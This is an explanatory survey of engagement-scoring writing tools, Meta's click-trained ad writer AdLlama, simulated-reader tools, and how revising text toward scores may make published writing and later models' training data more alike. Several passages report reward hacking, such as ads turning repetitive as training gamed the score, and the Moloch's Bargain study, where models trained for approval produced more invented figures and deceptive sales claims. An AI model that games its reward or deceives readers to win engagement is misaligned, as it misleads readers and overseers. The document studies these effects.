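# Writing assistants that score drafts for engagement, and their effect on the text future models learn from

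## How scoring tools could change what models learn

An engagement-scoring assistant is a writing tool that predicts how readers will respond to a draft and suggests or makes changes to increase the predicted engagement. Engagement means countable reader responses, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares or signatures. Companies sell these tools for advertisements, headlines, emails and social media posts. Many run on large language models, which learn to write from enormous collections of existing text and are the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT.

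If many people revise their writing towards similar scores, their writing may become more alike, and later language models will learn from it. This loss of variety across writers, in wording, style or content, is called homogenization. It can happen without any fall in quality, since headlines can be well made and still be nearly identical. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) describes this risk for AI writing help in general, noting that models that learn from homogenized text could spread the sameness further.

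Unlike a scoring tool, a grammar checker compares a sentence with the conventions of the language, and its corrections mostly stay the same whoever the reader is. A general chatbot will rewrite a post on request but doesn't predict readers' reactions unless the user asks. It can easily become a scoring tool, though, because a user only has to ask which of two headlines is more clickable. Grammarly (2025), a writing-software company, launched in the same product a proofreader, a chat assistant and an agent that predicts a chosen reader's reactions.

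### Where the score comes from

Some developers build scoring tools by collecting texts along with the response each one got, then training a model to give higher scores to the texts that did better. A model that scores text this way is usually called a reward model. Anyword's *What Is the Predictive Performance Score?* describes a score from 0 to 100 based on comparing a text with a large database of similar content, presumably with a record of how that content performed.

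Other tools have a language model play the reader or judge instead of using such records. In *iRULER* (2026), a research prototype, a model rates a draft against a rubric and the system turns the ratings into a score out of 100. Engagement can be one of the rubric's criteria.

A score can also come from fixed rules about the text. CoSchedule's *Headline Studio Free, Basic and Premium plans* lists word count, character count, headline type, reading grade level and sentiment among the factors its headline score rates. Someone may have based these rules on what readers click, but a tool can apply them without new evidence about readers.

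These sources can disagree badly. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used records from Upworthy, a news site that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. They asked a language model with eight billion parameters which of two headlines readers would click, and it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After they trained the same model on the click records, it was right 86.5% of the time. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, a far stronger model that they did not train on the records, reached 72.1%. The pairs were fairly easy because Jung and An kept only headlines whose click rates clearly differed, and the trained model had learned from earlier headlines on the same site. Every text-only method they tried for predicting how long people watch a video performed close to chance.

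*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) reports a similar shortfall in the Upworthy archive. A language model's raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers, but a correction based on human data closed the gap.

A scorer that makes the same mistake for every user pushes their writing in one direction as strongly as an accurate scorer would, so accuracy may not be the most important factor in homogenization.

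### What a tool does with the score

The simplest way to use a scoring tool is to rank several drafts and keep the top one. Artificial Societies, which makes a tool for LinkedIn posts, says it generates 100 variants of a post and tests them alongside the original on a simulated audience. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) describes a system that ranks candidate news headlines and selects the one each reader is most likely to click. Choosing separately for each reader might preserve some variety, since different people can get different headlines.

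A writer can also edit until the score rises. CoSchedule's tool includes a thesaurus of words that can raise the score, and the company advises customers to plan for two to four analyses or generations per published piece. The weights in a score can then affect what the writer changes first. In an example from *iRULER*, a draft gets 3 out of 5 on clarity, engagement and brand alignment and 2 on creativity, for a total of 56. Creativity carries 20% of the weight, so raising it by one level adds four points, while the same step on the heaviest criterion adds six. A writer who cared only about the total would leave creativity until last. *Review Arcade* (2026) automates this kind of loop for scientific papers, with one language model reviewing the paper and another editing it in response, repeatedly. It uses the term "gaming" for revising solely to satisfy the automated reviewer.

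Developers can also use the score to train the writing model itself. The model produces texts, the scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) did this with clicks on advertisements in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. Users of such a model may never see a score, because their first draft already leans towards text that scores well. The score need not favour sameness, though. *RELATE* (2026) trains an advertising model on a reward that counts diversity along with quality and the conversion rate, the share of people who go on to buy or sign up.

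### The chain from tool to model

A scoring tool can change what later models learn only if it changes the text that people publish, that text enters a pretraining corpus, and the corpus then changes the model. A pretraining corpus is the large body of text, drawn mostly from the web, from which a language model first learns. Each of these three steps can fail without the others failing, and no known study covers all three.

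The best evidence on whether scoring tools change what people write would come from an experiment that randomly assigns people to write with a scoring assistant, with an ordinary AI assistant that gives no score, or alone. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether the score made the texts alike or whether any language model would have done so. Data from real platforms can show what happens at scale, but people there choose whether to use the tool, and those who do may have written differently anyway.

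In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe the public web as the largest source of text for training language models. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Machine-revised text is therefore present on the web, where developers collect training data. The estimate does not distinguish pages that someone revised for engagement from pages that a chatbot wrote. Developers also filter what they collect, and some scored writing, such as private email, never reaches the public web. Direct evidence would be a count of the score-revised texts that remain in a training corpus after filtering.

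Researchers could test whether less varied training data leads models to write less varied text by training two models on corpora that match in size, topic and quality but differ in variety, then comparing the variety of their output. The closest existing experiments study model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on text from earlier models. But those experiments use text that models wrote from scratch, and human drafts revised by a tool may have a weaker effect.

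### Measuring sameness

Researchers often start by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They then measure how similar two texts are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean pairwise similarity is the average of this cosine over all pairs of texts in the collection.

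Suppose posts A, B and C have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for this example. Each embedding has length one, so the cosine similarity of two posts is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, which is 0 for A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.8 for B and C. The mean is 0.47. If a tool then revises B so that its embedding becomes (0.8, 0.6), the similarities become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, and the mean rises to 0.79, even though only one post changed.

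Padmakumar and He apply the same idea one essay at a time. For an essay d in the set D of essays on one topic, their score is

hom(d) = (1 / (|D| − 1)) × Σ sim(d, d′),

where |D| is the number of essays and the sum runs over every other essay d′ in the set. They then average the scores. Staying within a topic matters, because a group of writers who all turned to the same subject would otherwise look as if their writing had converged.

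A cruder measure, which needs no embeddings, divides the number of distinct words in a collection by the total number of words. "The cat sat" and "the dog sat" contain six words, four of them distinct, which gives 0.67. If both writers produce "the cat sat", the ratio drops to 0.5. *GHTM* (2025), a study of Bengali text, points out that the ratio also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. A comparison between two collections therefore means little unless they are about the same size. The ratio also depends heavily on the unit counted. In Padmakumar and He's 100 essays by people writing without AI, it was 0.119 for single words and 0.991 for five-word sequences.

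A worse problem with mean pairwise similarity is that very different collections can have the same average. For example, if a collection contains two copies each of two posts, and the two posts have a similarity of 0, the mean over its six pairs is 0.33. A collection of four different texts, each with a similarity of 0.33 to the others, has the same mean.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They controlled the number of topics in each collection, how evenly the texts were spread across the topics and how far apart the topics were. They advise against mean pairwise distance, which falls as mean pairwise similarity rises. It ordered collections of real sentences only about half as well as it ordered simulated data, and its performance varied with the embedding model. Their test used single sentences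 from Wikipedia, so the ranking of measures might differ for whole posts or essays.

Texts can also become more similar in some respects but not others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses 25 metrics that cover meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses a set of embedding-based and word-based measures chosen in advance, which guards against reporting only those that changed. Mean pairwise similarity is still common, and a result based on it is more trustworthy when a word-based measure gives the same result.

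### How better texts can make a duller collection

Variety is a property of a collection of texts, so a writer who compares a draft with its revision can see whether the revision is better but not whether many other people have made the same change. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment on short stories. Readers gave higher ratings to stories whose writers had access to AI-generated ideas, but those stories resembled one another more than stories by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

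Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, put the dilemma into a mathematical model. Each author chooses a degree of conformity λ, from 0 (entirely the author's own style) to 1 (entirely the AI model's style). The reward for closeness to the model's style is b, the cost of abandoning one's own style is c, and the value of standing out from other authors is θ. If all authors share these values and b is larger than 2θ, each of them does best at

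λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c),

while the choice that maximizes everyone's total payoff is

λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c).

With made-up values of b = 3, c = 2 and θ = 1, authors go halfway to the shared style, when a third of the way would be best for the group. They go too far because each author who moves towards the shared style leaves the others with less to stand out against, and authors don't take that loss into account. An engagement score that rewards the shared style would in effect raise b.

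In this model, when all authors conform to the same degree, retraining the AI on their writing moves the shared norm but leaves the authors exactly as far apart as a fixed AI would. In simulations where authors conformed to different degrees, retraining reduced variety further. These results come from theory and simulations about style, and nobody has yet estimated b, c or θ from real writers.

### When the score becomes the target

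Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this problem arises both when developers train a model on a score and when they use it to pick the best of several outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that in the second case, under broad conditions, optimizing harder for an imperfect score can help up to a single threshold and do harm beyond it.

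When Jung and An only prompted the eight-billion-parameter model to judge headlines, it favoured those phrased as questions, even though question headlines lowered clicks in the Upworthy tests. A tool that ranked drafts with that model would choose more question headlines, so its users would see higher scores but get fewer clicks.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly ranking can affect which suggestions users see. Suppose a writing tool generates five suggestions independently, each with a 20% chance of opening with a question. The tool shows the user only the suggestion with the highest score, and its scorer always ranks questions first. The chance that none of the five opens with a question is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the user sees a question about 67% of the time, although the underlying model hasn't changed. With 100 suggestions, practically every opening would be a question.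 If the scorer favoured questions only half the time and otherwise chose at random, the share with five suggestions would be about 44%.

Whether the 67% counts as homogenization depends on how the openings are sorted. If there were originally five equally common kinds, such as questions, claims, anecdotes, statistics and quotations, the chance that two posts open the same way rises from 20% to 48%. If the same posts are sorted only into questions and everything else, that chance falls from 68% to 56%.

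If a later model learned only from these posts and copied their habits exactly, it would open with a question 67% of the time before any ranking. Applying the same best-of-five tool to its drafts would raise the share to 99.6%. Real corpora also contain a great deal of other text, so the actual shift would be smaller, by an amount that depends on the share of scored text that makes it into training.

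## Meta's ad writer trained on clicks

Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers a feature called Text Generation. An advertiser types the text of an ad and a language model suggests other versions. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, or write more versions by hand, and can run up to five versions of one ad. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

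The feature launched in November 2023 with a model trained to imitate example rewrites, which a larger language model had produced under instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". An improved version also learned from rewrites by human contractors. In early 2024 Meta tested a successor, AdLlama, which Jiang and colleagues had trained to write ads that draw more clicks.

Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023), in *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, credit a 2019 system, several years older than AdLlama, with pioneering the use of predicted clicks as a reward for an ad-writing model. AdLlama stands out mainly for the size of its field test.

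### From pairs of ads to a score

Before Text Generation existed, Meta let advertisers write several versions of an ad's text and test them against each other. The versions had the same image, title and target audience, so Jiang and colleagues attribute differences in click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) to the wording. The wording may not explain quite all of the difference, because Meta's system optimizes delivery during the test and may have shown each version to different kinds of people.

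They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had at least 2,000 views, which gave them about seven million pairs, all written by people. They then trained a reward model on the pairs. For a prompt x, it gives a text y a score r(x, y), and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that the first text gets the higher click-through rate:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

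Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to give the texts that won high probabilities. Jiang and colleagues also tried a model that predicted each ad's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

### Training the writer

The next stage trained the writing model to raise this score, a technique called reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with performance feedback, because the score comes from the behaviour of thousands of Facebook users instead of the opinions of hired raters. They look for the writing model π that maximizes the average of

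r(x, y) − β KL(π, π_ref) − α length(y),

with prompts from about 5.5 million human-written examples.

The first term is the reward model's score for the new ad. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the model before this stage of training. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and β sets how much the score must rise to offset a given divergence. The third term subtracts α for every token (a word or piece of a word), because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

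Only the KL term protects variety, and only indirectly. It would penalize a model that wrote the same ad every time, because that model would differ greatly from a starting model that wrote many different ones. But the objective treats each prompt separately, and no term in it compares the ads of different advertisers.

The penalties didn't fully stop the model from gaming the score, a problem Goodhart's law predicts. Training reliably raised scores, but after a certain number of steps the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore saved the model at several points and chose among the saved versions using a small round of human judgments and a second reward model trained on different data. These checks can catch bad ads, but they probably wouldn't detect that a good ad closely resembled thousands of other good ads.

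### The field test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the improved imitation model. They created about 640,000 ad variations in that time. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the data support an improvement more strongly than any exact size. Dividing all clicks by all views gives a larger gap, 3.04% with the imitation model and 3.44% with AdLlama.

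Both groups had an AI writer, so the test measured how much training on clicks added to a tool that already rewrote ads. It can't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than unaided people, or whether either model made ads more alike than they would have been without AI. The click-through rate covered all the ads aimed at an immediate response that an advertiser created during the test, which may include some written without either model.

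Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers accepted more of the model's suggestions. If so, training a model on clicks can change both what it writes and how much of its writing people publish. Ads could still become less varied overall if a larger share of the versions came from one model.

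### How a weak scorer can shift a lot of text

The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of pairs it had not been trained on. The click-trained model in Jung and An's headline study did much better, but on easier pairs.

Some of the apparent errors probably come from noise in the click data. Suppose two ads have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views, the minimum for the training data. The weaker ad will come out ahead by chance about 36% of the time, and even a perfect scorer would seem wrong in those cases. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, found a pattern consistent with this on an online shopping platform. A model trained on products with at most 100 views ordered pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500 views.

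A prediction that is right 57% of the time is not much use to someone choosing between two ads. In training, however, the same scorer judges a huge number of ads, so its random errors tend to cancel out and its consistent preferences add up. The size of the resulting shift also depends on β. If training reached the exact optimum and there were no length penalty, the model would write each text with a probability proportional to

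π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

As an invented example, suppose 20% of the starting model's ads contain a command such as "Shop now", and the scorer gives those ads 0.28 points more than otherwise similar ads. The earlier formula converts that gap to a 57% chance of winning. Training raises the share of ads with a command from 20% to 25% if β = 1, and to 80% if β = 0.1.

Real training usually stops before the optimum, so the shift would be smaller. But its size wouldn't depend on whether commands really draw more clicks.

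### Systems that learn from their own ads

AdLlama went through one round of training on historical data. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the process with the results of AI-written ads, which could help a model pick up new trends. The scorer would then also be training on ads that an earlier scorer had influenced, and the theory of repeated selection covers this case.

Chen and colleagues carried out one such round for Taobao and Tmall, two shopping platforms owned by Alibaba. Their model wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products, partly by imitating past ads that had drawn many clicks. The titles ran for two weeks alongside human-written ones. Whenever an AI-written title got a higher click-through rate than the human-written one, Chen and colleagues added the pair to the training data, giving more weight to pairs with a large difference and to pairs whose result recurred in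 a parallel test.

In a new test on a million products, the retrained model's titles beat the human ones 60.2% of the time, and their overall click-through rate was 4.76% higher. After full deployment the gain was 1.11%. The AdLlama test made no such comparison with human writing. But the training data left out every case in which the human title won. The human title was always the example to avoid, so the model had little chance to learn what was good about merchants' titles.

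A system at the Chinese search company Baidu comes closer to a continuous loop. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes ad descriptions and is trained with a reward that includes predicted clicks. The click predictor is updated every day on new data from the live ad system. The ad writer has served more than 140,000 advertisers since late May 2026, so the predictor presumably learns partly from data on the writer's own ads. The loop closes only when Wei and colleagues retrain the writer with the updated predictor, and they don't report how often they do this.

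Clicks are only part of the writer's reward. Other models check whether a description is informative and matches the advertiser's page. In one example, a draft for an electric piano included an offer of free shipping, which the seller had not made. The checking model flagged the claim, and the next draft omitted it.

A loop like this doesn't need a pretraining corpus, because the company's click data goes straight back into its own models. It could make a platform's ads more alike even if none of them ever reached a general language model. None of these experiments tests whether such ads do reach general models.

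Meta has since moved partly in the same direction. PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026) describes text suggestions that draw on past ad performance, and a tool, still in testing in June 2026, that uses each round of results to inform the next ad. Meta's marketing chief says more than eight million advertisers use the company's generative AI tools to make ads. PPC Land doesn't say whether Meta retrains the writing model on the results; it could instead include them in the model's prompt. Meta (2025) also describes a "generative ads model" called GEM, but it learns from engagement data which ads to recommend and doesn't write them.

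Jiang and colleagues point to *Causal Alignment* (Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra, 2024), which improves a language model for marketing email using A/B tests, where readers are randomly assigned different versions. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models* (2026) recommends a smaller role for the scorer, with predictive models used to help choose which generated ads to test and live experiments used to find the winners. Readers' responses can then overrule the scorer's ranking, but only among the ads chosen for testing.

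### What training on clicks does to variety

Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether AdLlama made ads more alike. They list the diversity of all the ads on the platform as a topic for future work. Advertisers have their own reason to care about diversity because of "ad fatigue", which Murakami and colleagues describe as people losing interest after seeing the same ads too often.

*RELATE*, another Baidu system, provides the most direct evidence that an engagement reward can narrow wording. Its developers trained versions of the same writer, adding one type of reward at a time. With rewards only for length and format, the diversity score was 0.478. Adding a reward for predicted conversions cut it to 0.211. A further reward for diversity raised it to 0.894, but the predicted conversion rate fell from 0.450% to 0.320%.

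The diversity score in *RELATE* penalizes phrases that occur often across the generated ads. The developers used the same measure for training and evaluation, so it's no surprise that the diversity reward improved it. The earlier drop in the score is more informative because training did not yet target diversity. But the score measures only repeated phrases, so ads that make the same pitch in different words can still score well.

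Results from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu are harder to reconcile with this. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Quality* that optimizing for quality or clicks often produces similar headlines, and they trained a model on both a click reward and a diversity reward. When they removed the diversity reward, the average cosine similarity between headlines for the same ad rose from 0.289 to 0.330, and the headlines covered 49% of 16 predefined styles, down from 63%.

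Without the click reward, similarity between headlines rose to 0.317 and style coverage fell to 47%. If the click reward had been making headlines more alike, removing it should have made them more varied. The diversity reward was still active and might have hidden some of the effect of clicks, but that doesn't explain why variety fell.

Wang and colleagues measured variety among the headlines for a single ad, and Wei and colleagues did the same for descriptions. A model could score well on such a measure by writing ten very different headlines for one hotel and nearly the same ten for every other hotel. Measuring homogenization requires comparing the ads of different advertisers in the same line of business. Meta assigned the two models at random in its 2024 test, so it could compare the ads from that test this way to see whether training on clicks made ads more alike than imitation did.

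## Tools that simulate readers

AdLlama's scorer learned from records of real clicks. A company without such records can have a language model play the reader instead. The tool can then predict how a particular person, such as the writer's manager, will react to a draft, even though nobody has collected that person's past reactions. But the writer then revises towards what a language model expects people to like.

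### Grammarly's predicted reactions and grades

In August 2025, Grammarly launched two tools that simulate readers, Reader Reactions and AI Grader. According to Grammarly's *Reader Reactions user guide*, Reader Reactions infers the intended audience from the draft's content and style, and the user can pick a different one. Grammarly's *Predict your impact with Reader Reactions* also describes custom profiles for people the user often writes to, such as a boss, professor or client. The tool predicts what the chosen reader will remember and ask, and what might confuse them. Bars beside the text mark passages that could change, and the user can ask for an example rewrite, then insert or dismiss it.

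Grammarly's AI Grader predicts a student's grade using either a rubric the student uploads or built-in guidelines. It also suggests changes, and the predicted grade moves as the student accepts them. In August 2025, Grammarly's *Predict your grade with AI Grader* also promised predictions based on the instructor's grading habits. Grammarly had dropped that promise by September 2026. Its *AI Grader user guide* cautions that the tool is not a "replica" of the professor.

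Barker (2025), in *Grammarly Revisited*, tried AI Grader and Reader Reactions for Carleton College. At the time, AI Grader searched the web for student reviews and syllabi connected with the named instructor. It often checked whether the paper engaged with the instructor's speciality, so a Shakespeare paper might lose marks for ignoring Tolstoy if the professor worked on Russian literature. Barker thought Reader Reactions could help a writer see a draft from an outside perspective, but found that the text it offered to insert almost always felt out of place. This was one person's trial, and it didn't compare the tools' predictions with real reactions or grades.

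Neither tool predicts clicks or likes, so both are borderline cases of engagement scoring. They could still make writing more alike. Students in one class upload the same rubric, and students who have no rubric all get the same built-in guidelines. If a whole class followed the advice about Tolstoy, every Shakespeare paper would gain a passage on Tolstoy. Few class papers or work emails would reach a pretraining corpus, though.

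### Simulated audiences for social media

Social media posts are more often public, and some tools predict engagement with them directly. FeedHive, for example, advertises that users can see how different audience segments might react to a post and estimate its relative engagement before publishing it.

Artificial Societies, the company that tests 100 variants of a LinkedIn post, simulates a more elaborate audience. One of its founders, p-sharpe, writes in *Launch HN* (2025) that its personas are based on real people's public profiles and connected in a network that imitates social influence. The personas react to a draft and to one another, and a simulation takes 30 seconds to two minutes.

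The founders reported an R² of 0.78 for LinkedIn posts, meaning that their predictions accounted for 78% of the variation in performance. If the posts came from many authors, a model could achieve this mainly by using the size of each author's following. That would be of less help to a writer choosing between two drafts, who needs to know which will do better with the same followers. The founders also said that the simulated spread of a message was the best single predictor among posts by the same authors, but their announcement gave no figure for that comparison.

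Artificial Societies claimed in a launch post on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, that its LinkedIn tool was twice as accurate as ChatGPT. The company has since moved towards large corporate customers. It now reports 2.5 million personas and 95% "distribution accuracy", which seems to measure how closely simulated answers match people's answers, not how well the system predicts engagement.

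Independent tests of the product are hard to find. A market research director who commented on the launch tried two email headlines. The headline for a service under consideration scored 88, and the one for a service the director was fairly sure didn't work scored 81. Two headlines can't establish much, but a tool that gives nearly everything a high score would be little help in choosing a product to sell.

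AIMultiple, a technology research firm, tested a similar method by having language models predict which of two LinkedIn posts by the same author would get more engagement. Its scores for models including o3 and Claude Opus 4 range from 0.52 to 0.60, apparently on a scale where guessing would score 0.5. For Every's *I Cloned 2,000 Hacker News Users to Predict Viral Posts*, the writer created 1,903 personas from real commenters on the technology forum. The personas identified viral headlines 60% of the time. Newer models may do better, as Opus 5.5 did on Jung and An's headline pairs, though those pairs were fairly easy.

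### Training a writer on simulated readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated readers to train the writing model itself. They wanted to know whether competing for an audience's approval would make a model less honest. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions for social media were to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

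The readers were copies of GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. El and Zou print two of the biographies as examples, both of film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For every source text, the model wrote two versions, and each character commented on both and chose one.

El and Zou tried two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce only the version that won the vote, including the reasoning the model had written beforehand. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments of all 20 characters, which might teach it why one version won.

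Training on the majority's choice can turn a mild preference into a strong one. If each of 20 readers independently has a 60% chance of preferring a plain post to a funny one, and ties are split evenly, the plain post will win the majority vote and become the training example about 81% of the time. When the funny post loses, the text feedback keeps the comments of readers who liked it, without the post itself.

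### What the gains and costs measure

In the best-known result, Qwen gained 7.5% in engagement on the social media task while producing 188.6% more disinformation. After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons, so the 7.5% is the number of percentage points above an even split, not an increase in likes. The share of posts that El and Zou counted as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 test posts.

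The table gives the results for text feedback with the 20 characters as readers. In the elections and social media rows, "flagged" means GPT-4o found numbers in the text that were not in the source. In the sales rows, it means GPT-4o found an unfair or deceptive practice.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
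| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

"Disinformation" is a strong word for what the check detects. In one example, a post put the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, at 80, when the article reported at least 78. This error matters in crisis reporting, but a far more misleading post would pass if it contained no new numbers. El and Zou compared the check with human labels on 20 social media examples, and it matched 18 of them, but 20 is a small sample for judging a measure that flags fewer than one post in ten.

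The social media result also depends heavily on the model. Llama's posts won more votes after training, yet fewer of them contained invented numbers. El and Zou then repeated the experiments with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Across both kinds of readers, both models and both training methods, invented numbers in posts rose in three of eight cases, all with Qwen, and fell in the other five. Misleading sales claims and populist language rose in all eight, so they are more consistent evidence that competition makes models misbehave than the invented numbers in posts, which are the source of the paper's most striking figure.

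Some of the other headline figures paired in the abstract come from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama trained with text feedback. In the version with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%. The elections figures combine Llama's gain with the harmful effects found in Qwen.

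El and Zou tested one result on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, and the participants chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated readers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so they seem to have predicted people's average preference well here. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 suggests. El and Zou ran no such test for campaign statements or social media posts. They note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalize made-up facts.

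The researchers also didn't measure how varied the statements were. The closest they came was a check for populist language, such as "take back" and "fight for the people". Qwen used such language in 26.7% of campaign statements before training and about 30% afterwards. More candidates may therefore have been using the same stock phrases, but the statements could have become more varied in other ways. The experiment shows that simulated readers can change what a model writes, but the researchers didn't follow the text to publication or into later models.

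### Why a simulated reader may favour typical text

Developers usually train chatbots on human judgments of which answers are better. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people making these judgments favour familiar text even when it is no more useful, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. This bias fits psychological findings that people tend to like things they have seen before and to find easily processed text more truthful.

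They model the score that a rater's preferences imply for a text y, written in response to a prompt x, as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε.

Here r_true is the text's real usefulness and ε is noise. The middle term measures how typical the text is by the probability that a base model would write it. A base model is one trained only on a pretraining corpus. If α is positive, raters give extra credit to predictable text.

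To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers with human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness, but raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

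If developers then train a model to maximize this score, with the same kind of KL penalty as AdLlama's, the ideal result gives each text a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Since γ is greater than 1, common texts become more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a base model chooses among four equally good ways to open a post, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α and β are both 0.5, γ is 2 and the probabilities become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. If α stays at 0.5 but β is 0.1, γ is 6 and the most common opening rises to 84%. The chance that two posts open the same way rises from 30% to 39% when γ is 2, and to 72% when γ is 6.

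The estimates of α can't go straight into this formula, because they use the average log-probability per token while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. Even when answers are matched on correctness, the more predictable one may be clearer, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. The raters were also judging helpfulness, and people scrolling through a feed may reward surprise more than people grading a chatbot do.

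*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate examples can end up either less or more varied than the text they are meant to match, depending on the model and dataset.

A simulated reader could inherit typicality bias from the ratings used to train it. It might also favour text that resembles its own writing, which El and Zou mention as a possible weakness of their method. A crowd of simulated readers may also contain less disagreement than its size suggests. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines models used as survey respondents. On questions where the answers should have been spread evenly over the options, a model gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. Giving the copies different biographies may produce more disagreement, but adding copies of one model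 doesn't add independent opinions as adding people does.

To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several at once, along with their probabilities. For example, they ask for five jokes about coffee instead of one. This increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A writing tool could use the method to produce more varied drafts, but much of that variety would be lost if one scorer then picked the same kind of draft for everyone.

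### Similar answers across models and judges

Competing tools may not protect variety, because their underlying models may share habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers per model to each request. In 79% of cases, the mean pairwise similarity of one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

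Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but comparing against them overstates the convergence, because two people who both describe iPhone cases will write similar texts without copying each other. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, which used a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Some convergence remains, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same request.

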